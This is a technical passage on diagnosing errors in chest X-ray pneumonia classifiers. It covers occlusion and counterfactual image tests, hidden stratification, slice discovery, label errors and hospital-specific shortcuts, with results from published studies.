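A more radical answer is to replace the network with one whose reasoning people can inspect. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review of cancer research, recommends such designs where feasible, including prototype-based classifiers. During training, a prototype-based classifier selects a limited set of typical image patches, for example 20 from films labelled pneumonia and 20 from films without it. It then scores a new film by its similarity to each patch. If the film's best match with one pneumonia patch is 0.9 and that patch has a weight of 2, the patch adds 1.8 to the logit, and the doctor can look at the two images side by side.

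This improves on a heatmap in two ways. First, the explanation includes a reason, "this area resembles that patch from an earlier patient", which a radiologist can dispute. Second, an auditor can check all 40 patches before the hospital switches the system on. If one shows the word "PORTABLE", the auditor can spot the shortcut without waiting for it to cause an error.

Some of the objections to saliency maps also apply to this design. The network computes similarity from its internal numbers, so it may match two patches by contrast when a radiologist would compare their shapes. If a prototype comes from a mislabelled film, the error carries over to every film that resembles the prototype. The similarities add up to the score, just as the cells of a class activation map do, so a confident false alarm will come with convincing matches. Developers who claim that prototypes protect patients should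 have to meet the same test as the makers of heatmaps, by showing that the matches identify wrong flags at a new hospital better than the margin does.

An investigator at a hospital with a disputed film has to explain the network that made the error and can't wait for a different kind of classifier. A suspicious spot on the network's saliency map becomes evidence only when someone removes that spot from the film and the network's score changes.

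## Testing a suspected cause with altered images and similar cases

A bright spot over a breathing tube on the heatmap suggests that the network flagged pneumonia in response to the tube. If so, the same film should get a lower score without the tube, and the network should raise more false alarms for other patients with tubes than for patients without them. The investigator can test the first prediction by removing the tube with an image editor and rescoring the film, but needs labelled films from many patients to test the second.

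### Editing the disputed film

Suppose the film scores 0.62, the threshold is 0.50, and painting over the tube lowers the score to 0.35. The investigator should record the change in the logit, which falls by 1.11 (from 0.49 to −0.62), and whether the decision flipped. The logit measures the effect better than the score does, because the sigmoid compresses scores near 0 and 1. The same drop of 1.11 would lower a score of 0.99 only to 0.97. A flip shows that the edit would have changed the result the doctor saw, but the decision on a film that scores 0.51 may flip after almost any edit.

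Either result is hard to interpret without knowing how much an ordinary edit changes the logit for this film. To find out, the investigator can cover areas of the same size and shape elsewhere, such as the mirror-image position and 18 other places. If these 19 edits change the logit by between −0.3 and 0.2, the drop from covering the tube stands out, because an area with no special effect would have only one chance in 20 of producing the largest drop. The investigator should also repeat the edit with different fillings, such as the average grey of the surroundings or a blurred copy of them. If only a black strip lowers the score, the network may be reacting to the strip itself.

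| Drop in the logit | Flag disappears | Flag remains |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly larger than in the controls | The flag depended on the tube | The tube raised the score, but the rest of the film was enough for a flag |
| Similar to the controls | The film was near the threshold, and other edits might also remove the flag | No evidence that the tube mattered |

A flipped prediction does not prove that the tube is the only cause. In the earlier example of Shapley values, a film scored 0.62 with a hazy patch and a printed marker both visible, 0.30 without the marker and 0.20 without the patch. At a threshold of 0.50, the film is no longer flagged if either one is removed. Pasting the marker into other patients' films tests whether it can raise the score by itself or only in combination with something in the lungs.

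Editing images can also rule out a suspected cause. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes a chest film classifier that seemed to depend slightly on whether a film was rotated. The test for such dependence measures AUROC twice, first on positive films from the group where a disease is common and negative films from the group where it is rare, and then on the reverse. A classifier that relies on the group will have a higher AUROC in the first arrangement. For rotation, the gap was 0.046, and the black corners of the films were an obvious possible cause. Filling in the corners reduced them from 4.6% to 0.2% of the film, but the gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, so they were not the cause.

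The gap for X-ray view was much larger, at 0.225. That suggests a shortcut, but part of the gap could arise because sicker patients have more AP films and may also have more obvious disease.

### Masks and crops

Covering the lungs tests the broader suspicion that the network can classify films without them. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tried this in *Mask of truth* (2024) for pneumonia and four other findings, using 93,203 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on five versions of the films: complete, without the lungs, without a rectangle around the lungs, with only the lungs, and with only the rectangle.

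The networks trained and tested without the rectangle reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60, so the rest of the film must contain further clues. A radiology resident who examined films without the lungs identified only 2 of the 35 findings present. The clues seem to be specific to PadChest, because on ChestX-ray14 these networks' AUROC fell to 0.52, compared with 0.62 for networks trained on complete films.

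These results show that information exists outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary network uses it. To test whether it does, Sourget and colleagues gave masked films to the networks trained on complete ones. For all five findings, these networks did better on films with the lungs masked out than on films showing only the lungs. For pneumonia, their AUROC on the lungs alone was near or below chance.

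Networks trained on images of the lungs alone performed well on such images, so the lungs contained usable evidence. The other networks had seen nothing like a pair of lungs cut out on a black background. By one measure, their internal representations of complete films were less similar to those of the cut-outs (0.76) than to those of films without lungs (0.90). Some of their poor performance may therefore come from the unfamiliar images rather than from ignoring the lungs.

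A classifier can also infer the diagnosis from the shape of a mask. In a parallel experiment on eye photographs, Sourget and colleagues covered the optic disc, then enlarged the covered area only for patients with glaucoma. The AUROC rose even though the enlargement removed more of the picture. On chest X-rays, a mask that follows the outline of the lungs can reveal the size of the heart or fluid at the lung bases. A rectangular mask hides the outline but also covers the heart.

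Cropping to the lungs removes markers and borders, but a tight crop can also remove evidence. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), masks that extended 15 pixels beyond the lungs lowered the average F1 of both networks tested, and masks that extended 50 pixels lowered it less. An investigator who crops a disputed film should therefore try several margins. If the flag disappears only at the tightest margin, the crop may have removed lung tissue or the edge of an opacity.

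### Edits by generative models

A painted patch leaves a visible mark and cannot show how a film would have looked in another view. Generative models, which are networks that produce images, can redraw the whole film with one property changed. The result is called a counterfactual image.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used such a model to add single findings to normal films and measured how four existing classifiers responded. All four changed their scores for findings that the researchers had not asked the model to add. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose chest X-ray model, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when other findings were added. A network that responds this way may detect that a patient is ill without distinguishing between illnesses.

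This interpretation requires edits that change only the intended finding, but these edits often changed others too. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic and found pneumonia in 89% of those meant to show it, but they saw no real films for comparison. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the films edited to show most other findings. Edema appeared in 46% of the films edited to show an enlarged heart, so a classifier that gave those films a higher score for edema was often right. Cooke and colleagues warn that the generator may also make changes that no reader can see.

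An investigator can measure some of these side effects before trusting a generated edit. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use three checks:

- Composition: ask the generator for no change. The film that comes back should match the original.
- Reversibility: change a property and then change it back. The result should again match the original.
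- Effectiveness: use separate classifiers to confirm that the chosen property changed and the others did not.

When their model changed the view of a film, a separate classifier recognised the new view 99.6% of the time, but its effusion result matched the original status only 72.6% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's own mistakes, but if a pneumonia score falls after such an edit, the generator may have removed fluid as well as changing the view. The composition check also provides a control for a single film, because any change in score after a request for no change comes from the redrawing.

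A result can be ambiguous even when the edit looks successful. In an example from *PRISM* (2025), a generator removed the medical devices from a film, but a classifier still reported them. The paper attributes this to the correlation between devices and pleural effusion in the data, which would mean the classifier used the fluid as a sign of a device. Traces of the device too faint for a person to see could also produce this result.

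### Counterfactual stress testing

Generated images are more useful if they predict what happens with real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested this for pneumonia on adult PA films from PadChest, and for breast density on mammograms from a collection called EMBED. The pneumonia test for a change of scanner had four steps:

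1. Train classifiers on films from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC. Three types of network, three random starts and two makes give 18 classifiers.
2. Train a generative model on films from both makes, without pneumonia labels. It encodes a film, replaces the make of scanner and redraws the film from the same code, which should preserve the patient's anatomy.
3. Measure how much each classifier's performance changes on the redrawn films.
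4. Measure the change on real films from the other make, selected to have the same mix of ages and pneumonia.

Performance here means average precision, which summarises the positive predictive value over all thresholds. For comparison, the team applied five classical alterations to the original films, such as more contrast or blur. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real changes in performance, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It also shows how often the counterfactual test correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

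| Task and change | Counterfactual test | Best classical alteration | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pneumonia, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Pneumonia, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Breast density, scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

The correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the test ranks the classifiers. The 18 classifiers form two groups of nine, because performance fell when the scanner changed in one direction and rose when it changed in the other. A test that separated the groups would get a high correlation even if it couldn't rank the classifiers within either group. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair, was 0.49 for the counterfactual test. Separating the groups perfectly and ordering each at random would give about 0.53. The scanner result is therefore good evidence that the simulation can predict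 whether a change will help or hurt performance, but weak evidence that it can identify the most robust classifier. For changes of recorded sex, tau was higher, at 0.70.

The counterfactual test also predicted the size of performance changes with uneven accuracy. When a change of scanner lowered performance, its predictions were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best classical alteration. When the change raised performance, simple blurring did about as well as the counterfactual test, with an average error of 0.031 compared with 0.032. On mammograms, the simulation underestimated how much performance would fall for some scanners.

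To use this method, a hospital needs films from the new scanner to train the generator, but it doesn't need to label them for pneumonia. Stammel and colleagues also had to assume which properties affect the image. Changing "recorded sex" may also change anything that correlates with sex in the data, including how technologists position patients. The evidence concerns averages over thousands of films, so redrawing one disputed film as if another scanner had taken it can suggest a cause but not establish one.

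### Hidden stratification

If an edit suggests that the tube caused the error, the investigator still needs to find out whether other patients are at risk of the same error. A label such as "pneumonia" covers many kinds of case, and a classifier may do badly on a kind that nobody has labelled separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification.

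Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 noticed that many of the missed patients had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax film in the test set by whether it showed one. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain, 0.77 without one, and 0.87 overall. The network tended to miss the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Since 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

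Looking through errors in this way takes little effort, but it depends on somebody noticing the pattern. The alternative is to list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test set accordingly. In a hip fracture dataset labelled this way, sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.900 for subtle fractures. But the list can include only the kinds of case its author thinks of, and new treatments can make it out of date.

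### Comparing recorded groups

The quickest search uses properties that the hospital already records, such as age, sex and view. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, compared men and women on the RSNA pneumonia set. They trained the same network five times from different random starts and averaged the five scores. They tested this average on 1,000 films, 250 with pneumonia and 250 others from each sex, using the same threshold for both sexes.

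| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.837 |
| Pneumonia films flagged, of 250 | 205 | 200 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55 | 73 |

The difference between women and men was mainly in false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary scans and antibiotics. The size of the gap in false alarm rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 14.5 percentage points. In the Grad-CAM maps of false alarms, less of the evidence was inside the lungs for women than for men (42.0% against 48.9%), but the interval for this difference includes zero. Breast shadows are a possible explanation, but Haupt and colleagues did not test it. They note that a test would require controlled edits such as masking.

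They also retrained the network with equal numbers from each group in every batch and a penalty for features that revealed the patient's sex. The retrained network gave 69 false alarms for women, four fewer than before, and 63 for men, eight more than before. The gap narrowed mostly because false alarms rose among men. The network now detected 215 of the men's pneumonia films and 201 of the women's, so the gap in sensitivity grew. Checking only the difference in false alarms would have missed both the increase among men and the wider gap in sensitivity.

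A classifier may perform differently on men and women because sex is correlated with another recorded property. If a larger share of women's films in a dataset were portable, poor performance on portable films would look like a sex difference. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, therefore adjusted each comparison for the other recorded properties. An investigator with enough films can do something similar by comparing men and women within each view and age group.

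Such patterns can be weak. An earlier paper, *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021), examined ten leading classifiers from a public competition on CheXpert, using 700 imaging studies that radiologists had labelled. For each classifier and each of five findings, which did not include pneumonia, it fitted a formula that predicted errors from the patient's age and sex and the views taken. Age was statistically significant in 24 of the 50 formulas. Having a side view was significant in two, about as many as a 5% significance level would produce by chance. Medical devices predicted errors for some classifiers, including two of the ten for consolidation. Averaged over all ten classifiers, however, none of these properties had a clear effect in one direction.

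The team also trained programs to recognise errors. The AUROC for separating errors from correct decisions was 0.595 with the clinical properties alone, 0.751 with the score's distance from the threshold, and 0.881 with the score and the clinical properties combined. But reversing the decisions most likely to be wrong raised F1 by only 0.002 on average, and by 0.008 for consolidation. Reversing a group of decisions makes the classifier more accurate only if more than half of them are wrong, and even a program that ranks errors well may find few such groups.

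### Clustering in the network's feature space

Hospital records omit many properties of X-ray films. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures are not always associated with the recorded properties. Slice discovery methods instead use software to group similar films, then look for groups with many errors.

The software usually works in a feature space, where each film is a point whose coordinates are numbers computed by a network, such as the 1,024 averages in DenseNet-121. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which divides the points into *k* groups, each gathered around its own mean. Among pneumothorax films, a drain appeared in 17% of a group with many errors and 84% of a group with few. The method had found the same pattern that the radiologist found by eye. It did not help with X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of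 the group with many errors and 26% of the group with few.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for failures of a network that detects enlarged hearts on CheXpert films. They sorted the films into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and image features from a separate network trained on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was below 60% in several groups and around 90% in most. When they compared films by 20 recorded properties instead, they found no group with accuracy as low. They defined the 15 groups on one set of films and measured accuracy on another, which guards against groups that look bad by chance.

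The groups did not correspond to age, sex or ethnicity, so someone would still have to work out what the films in each group had in common. The method also groups films by the classifier's predictions, so the films in a group with low accuracy may share little more than a score near the threshold.

Radiology reports can help identify what the films in a group have in common. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, introduced known faults into classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested whether software could find them. The software grouped films by their images, reports and file information, then listed words more common in the reports of misclassified films than in those of correctly classified films with the same label. For a pneumothorax classifier trained to associate devices with healthy lungs, these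 words included "tube" and "line".

The groups were less precise. Of the ten films that best represented the worst group, 57% belonged to the planted fault when the software used images alone, and 64% when it also used file information. Simply collecting all the errors gave 47%. When the fault was a set of wrong training labels, only three of the seven combinations of images, reports and file information did better than collecting all the errors.

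Feature spaces can also lack important small details. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tested five large image models on three chest X-ray collections. When a change covered less than 1% of the film, a classifier using a model's summary of the whole image detected it no better than chance. The change could be detected almost perfectly from the same models' summaries of small patches. If a network keeps missing small, faint opacities, clustering films by whole-image summaries may therefore scatter the missed cases among all the groups.

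### Clustering by image frequency

Training encourages a network to ignore differences between scanners, so those differences may also be faint in its feature space. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, therefore grouped films without using any network. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into waves. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail and noise. For each frequency *r*, they averaged the strength of the waves in all directions, which gives a profile *P*(*r*) for the film. The distance between two films is

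*d* = 1 − corr(*P*₁, *P*₂)

Two films whose profiles have the same shape are close together, even if one is brighter or has more contrast.

The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert films to detect atelectasis, consolidation or pleural effusion, but not pneumonia, and tested them on films from four collections. To check whether the frequency groups were meaningful, they compared them with random groups of the same size and the same mix of positive and negative films. The AUROC consistently varied more among the frequency groups than among the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. Two other types of network, ResNet and EfficientNet, gave similar results.

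A second method merged similar films step by step and put all groups of fewer than ten films into one outlier group. For pleural effusion on NIH films, the worst group had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.835 for all films. Dividing the same films by age, sex or view gave AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863. In the three collections that the networks were not trained on, the outlier group did worse than average in seven of nine comparisons and better in two. The differences ranged from −0.209 to +0.043.

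The slice with an AUROC of 0.645 appears to be the outlier group, which has the same AUROC. It is therefore a mixture of unusual films rather than one kind of film with a shared cause. Films with an unusual frequency profile deserve suspicion at a new hospital, but the profile doesn't show whether the classifier will do worse on them, or why. The outlier group did not stand out on films from CheXpert, the source of the training data.

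### When a group of 20 looks bad by chance

The more groups software examines, the more likely it is that at least one will have a high error rate by chance. The invented hospital's classifier made 110 errors on 1,000 patients, an error rate of 11%. Suppose software divides the patients into 50 groups of 20, and the errors have nothing to do with the groups. The average group then has 2.2 errors. The chance that a particular group has six or more is only 1.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 59%. Such a group has an error rate of at least 30%, so an investigator who reports it will seem to have found a real weakness in the classifier, even though the high rate is due to chance.

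Small groups are even less informative about missed pneumonia. A group of 20 would include about two patients with the disease, so missing one would make the classifier's measured sensitivity 50%.

To find out whether the pattern is real, the investigator needs fresh cases:

1. Write down a rule that anyone could apply to a new film, such as "a breathing tube is visible". For a group that software found, save the fitted groups and use them to assign new films.
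2. Leave out the disputed case and all the films that suggested the rule.
3. Decide how many new cases to collect and how many errors would count as confirmation.
4. Establish the truth for each new case without looking at the classifier's score, and count misses and false alarms separately.

With 100 new cases, an ordinary error rate of 11% would produce 18 or more errors only about 2% of the time, while a true rate of 30% would almost always do so. If the investigator counts 12 errors, the high error rate in the first group was probably due to chance.

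Confirming a slice does not establish why the classifier fails on it. Patients with breathing tubes are sicker than most, and more of them have portable films, so the classifier might fail on them for reasons unrelated to the tube. To test whether the tubes affect the scores, the investigator can edit them out of the new films, with control edits as before. If the scores fall clearly more than they do after the control edits, the network is reacting to the tubes, and the training data may show how it learned to do so.

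## Tracing the error to the training data

A network learns whatever predicts the labels on its training films. If breathing tubes raise its pneumonia score, the training films may include many patients with both a tube and a pneumonia label. The hospital with the disputed film rarely has the training films, so the vendor's developers usually have to check them. Anyone can check them if the network was trained on a public collection.

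Training data can lead to a wrong score in three main ways:

| Fault | Sign in the errors | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The network repeats the labels' own mistakes, such as calling heart failure pneumonia | Radiologists re-read a sample of training films, and retraining on corrected labels removes the errors |
| Missing or rare kinds of patient | Errors cluster in a group with few training films | Adding films from that group helps more than adding the same number of ordinary films |
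| Shortcut | False alarms when the feature appears without the disease, and misses when the disease appears without the feature | The feature alone predicts the training labels, and retraining without that link removes the errors |

A false alarm on a bedside X-ray of a patient with heart failure fits all three rows, so the signs are only a guide to which test to run.

### Wrong labels

Random label errors do less damage than one might expect. Let *q* be the true chance of pneumonia for films of a given appearance. If labelling software misses a share *a* of the films with pneumonia and wrongly marks a share *b* of the others, whatever the films look like, a network that fitted the labels perfectly would output

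*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, a film with a true chance of 0.9 gets a score of 0.73, and a film with a true chance of 0.1 gets 0.17. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, so the network still ranks patients correctly. Real networks have limited data and can memorise individual wrong labels, which makes their rankings somewhat worse.

Label errors that depend on what the film shows do more harm. If the software marks half of all heart failure films as pneumonia, a network that fits the labels perfectly will give those films a pneumonia probability of about 0.5. Labeling more films with the same software will not correct this.

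In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists check the labels of 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 for each of six categories. The radiologists accepted fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. For pneumonia, they accepted 45% and 40% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and 35% and 15% of the CheXpert labels.

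These figures are not error rates for the labels, since the 15% is only three films out of 20, the radiologists could only agree or disagree, and people who see only the image seldom make a definite diagnosis of pneumonia. The original reports provide firmer evidence. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert films, and for 64 of those the report supported the radiologist. The software had misread these reports, often by missing a negation. One film in MIMIC-CXR was labeled as pneumonia even though the conclusion of its report was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

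Developers who re-read their own training labels need to sample the negative films as well as the positive ones. ChestX-ray14 has 1,353 films labelled pneumonia and 110,767 without that label. If only 2% of the unlabelled films showed pneumonia, the collection would contain about 2,200 missed cases, more than the number it labels. Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues found errors of both kinds in *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (2020). Three radiologists re-read 100 random films from a sample of ChestX-ray14 that the team had enriched with pneumonia cases. Their majority vote contradicted four of the five positive labels and 16 of the 95 negative ones.

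### Missing or rare kinds of patient

Training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the labels. A group that supplies 1% of the films contributes about 1% of that average, so a network can do badly on the group while raising the average only slightly. If a kind of patient is missing from the training data, nothing in training corrects the network's scores for such patients.

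Rafferty and Rajan measured how classifier performance varied with patient age in three chest X-ray collections. They trained a DenseNet-161 network on each collection and averaged each network's AUROC over six categories, including pneumonia. The table also gives each age group's share of the collection.

| Age | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.597 (19.1%) | 0.851 (31.8%) | 0.682 (6.3%) |
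| 40 to 64 | 0.883 (48.6%) | 0.938 (56.3%) | 0.966 (31.1%) |
| 65 and over | 0.746 (32.3%) | 0.612 (11.9%) | 0.824 (62.6%) |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance on a group of patients closely follows the group's share of the data. The results on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 fit that conclusion, but those on PadChest do not. Patients aged 65 and over were the largest age group in PadChest, but performance was much worse for them than for the middle age group. The AUROC was also lower for women (0.913) than for men (0.958), although women made up 52.9% of the PadChest films. Films from some groups may be harder to read, for example because older patients often have several conditions at once.

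Developers can start by counting the training films that resemble the disputed one, but the count alone can't confirm that rarity caused the error. To test that, they can add more films of this kind, retrain, and compare the result with a network that received the same number of extra ordinary films. If they have no more to add, they can remove half of the similar films from the training set and retrain. A sharp rise in errors on such films would suggest that adding more would help.

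### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut in pneumonia detection is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

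The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on films from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They kept each patient's films in a single split, so no test patient appeared in training, and used the Indiana films only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia:

| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
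| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one of the two large sites did significantly worse at the other. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their training site, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

The network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test films. Within each hospital system, however, it was no better than a network trained on that system's films alone. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from comparing Mount Sinai films with NIH films. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would have scored 0.861.

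The jointly trained network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its 0.931 on the internal test but above both single-site networks. Pooling the data therefore made the internal test misleading, but did not make the network worse at a new hospital. At thresholds that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the network's specificity was 71% on the pooled films and 23% in Indiana.

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell which hospital a film came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 737 of 771 Indiana films. The metal markers that technologists place beside the patient were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the team divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about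 36 regions per film could each be used alone to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films with no errors in 6,254 films. Among patients with portable films, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The team later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with inverted brightness, which people noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A network trained on one hospital's films alone can therefore still learn to use the department to predict pneumonia.

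### Varying the prevalence on purpose

Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in many ways besides prevalence. To isolate its effect, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the distribution of cases between the sites changed:

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both sites pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
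| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the pneumonia rates differed between the sites, the better the network did on films from those sites. In the sets with the largest difference, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76, higher than the 0.739 the network achieved when the rates were equal. In the balanced set, knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well on films from the training sites and from Indiana.

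The experiment gives strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates internal results, and weaker evidence that the shortcut harms patients elsewhere. The Indiana score fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the worst case, but with 39 pneumonia films the two 95% intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

Labelling also caused part of the original gap in prevalence. The Mount Sinai software counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other sites were stricter. Differences in labelling can therefore create a shortcut even if the hospitals' patients are equally ill.

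### COVID-19 classifiers and perfect confounding

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took positive films from one source and negative films from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt classifiers of this kind. They took 408 positive films from an online collection of images from publications and websites, and the negatives from ChestX-ray14. The classifiers did very well on held-out films from these sources, but lost about half of their predictive performance on films from Spain.

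The team then trained networks on the Spanish films, whose positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but the networks again performed well on held-out films and poorly on the other dataset. The same happened with simpler networks, and with networks tested under a stricter definition that counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These checks make it less likely that the poor performance came from overly complex networks or a change in the label's meaning.

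Saliency maps highlighted side markers and image borders. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film lowered the positive film's logit by 5.63 and raised the negative film's by 13.85. Few or none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The test covered only one pair of films, so it shows that markers can strongly affect the classifier's output, but not how often they did.

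External testing does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals. If sicker patients have bedside (AP) films everywhere, a network that relies on the view will do fairly well at new hospitals, but it will give false alarms for patients who had a bedside film for some other reason. Zech and colleagues similarly warned, in discussing portable scanners, that a shortcut based on common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use.

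### The problem in 2025 and 2026

More recent datasets and networks have not removed these shortcuts. Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 to tell apart films from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and it correctly classified 90% to 100% of the films from each. They used only PA films, so differences in X-ray view can't explain the result.

They also trained seven types of network on each collection and tested them on all four. These are the AUROCs for DenseNet-161, averaged over the six categories:

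| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the datasets matter more than the type of network, although the type of network made a large difference for some pairs of training and test datasets. Among networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, the AUROC ranged from 0.543 to 0.880. The team trained each network with only one random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

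The drop to chance between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert is also surprising, because the same software labelled both datasets. The similar network that Chapagai and colleagues moved from NIH to Stanford films still ranked edema well. A mismatch in how the code prepared the images could also produce chance-level results, so an investigator who sees such a drop should rule that out before blaming the training data.

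Shortcuts can also lie inside the lungs. Cooke and colleagues suggest that training a network on many findings at once encourages it to use one finding as a stand-in for another when the two often occur together. For example, the network might give pneumonia a higher score whenever it detects fluid around the lung.

Larger models trained on both images and text have similar weaknesses. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, MedCLIP, and found patterns consistent with reliance on chest drains when it classified pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an older network. The comparison depends on drain labels, which were assigned by software for patients without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five films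 and found drains in three that the software had marked "no drain". They also found a skull X-ray in PadChest with labels for lung disease.

### Testing the data for a shortcut

A feature such as the hospital can explain an error only if it predicts the label in the training data, the network can detect it, and the network uses it.

For the first, developers can predict the label from the feature alone. If a share *s* of the positive films and a share *f* of the negative films have the feature, its AUROC is

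(1 + *s* − *f*) / 2

If 70% of pneumonia films and 30% of other films are portable, predicting pneumonia from portability alone gives an AUROC of 0.70. Developers then compute the network's AUROC separately for portable and non-portable films. If the network scores 0.80 overall but 0.65 within each group, much of its performance comes from comparisons between the groups, as it did for the jointly trained network of Zech and colleagues.

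For the second, they can train a network to predict the feature from the image. If it fails, the classifier probably can't use the feature either. They learn little from success when the feature is the hospital, because networks have identified the hospital almost perfectly in every test described here. They can then edit images to test whether the classifier uses the feature.

Retraining without the link gives the most direct evidence. Developers can select films so that each hospital has the same prevalence, as in the balanced set above, but this discards data. They can instead keep all the films and multiply each film's loss by a weight:

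weight = (share of all films with this label) / (share of this hospital's films with this label)

If 20% of all films are positive but 40% of one hospital's are, that hospital's positive films get a weight of 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, and its negative films get 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. After weighting, every hospital has a prevalence of 20%. When all the positives come from one source, the developers need new data, because neither method works without films from which to learn the difference between source and disease.

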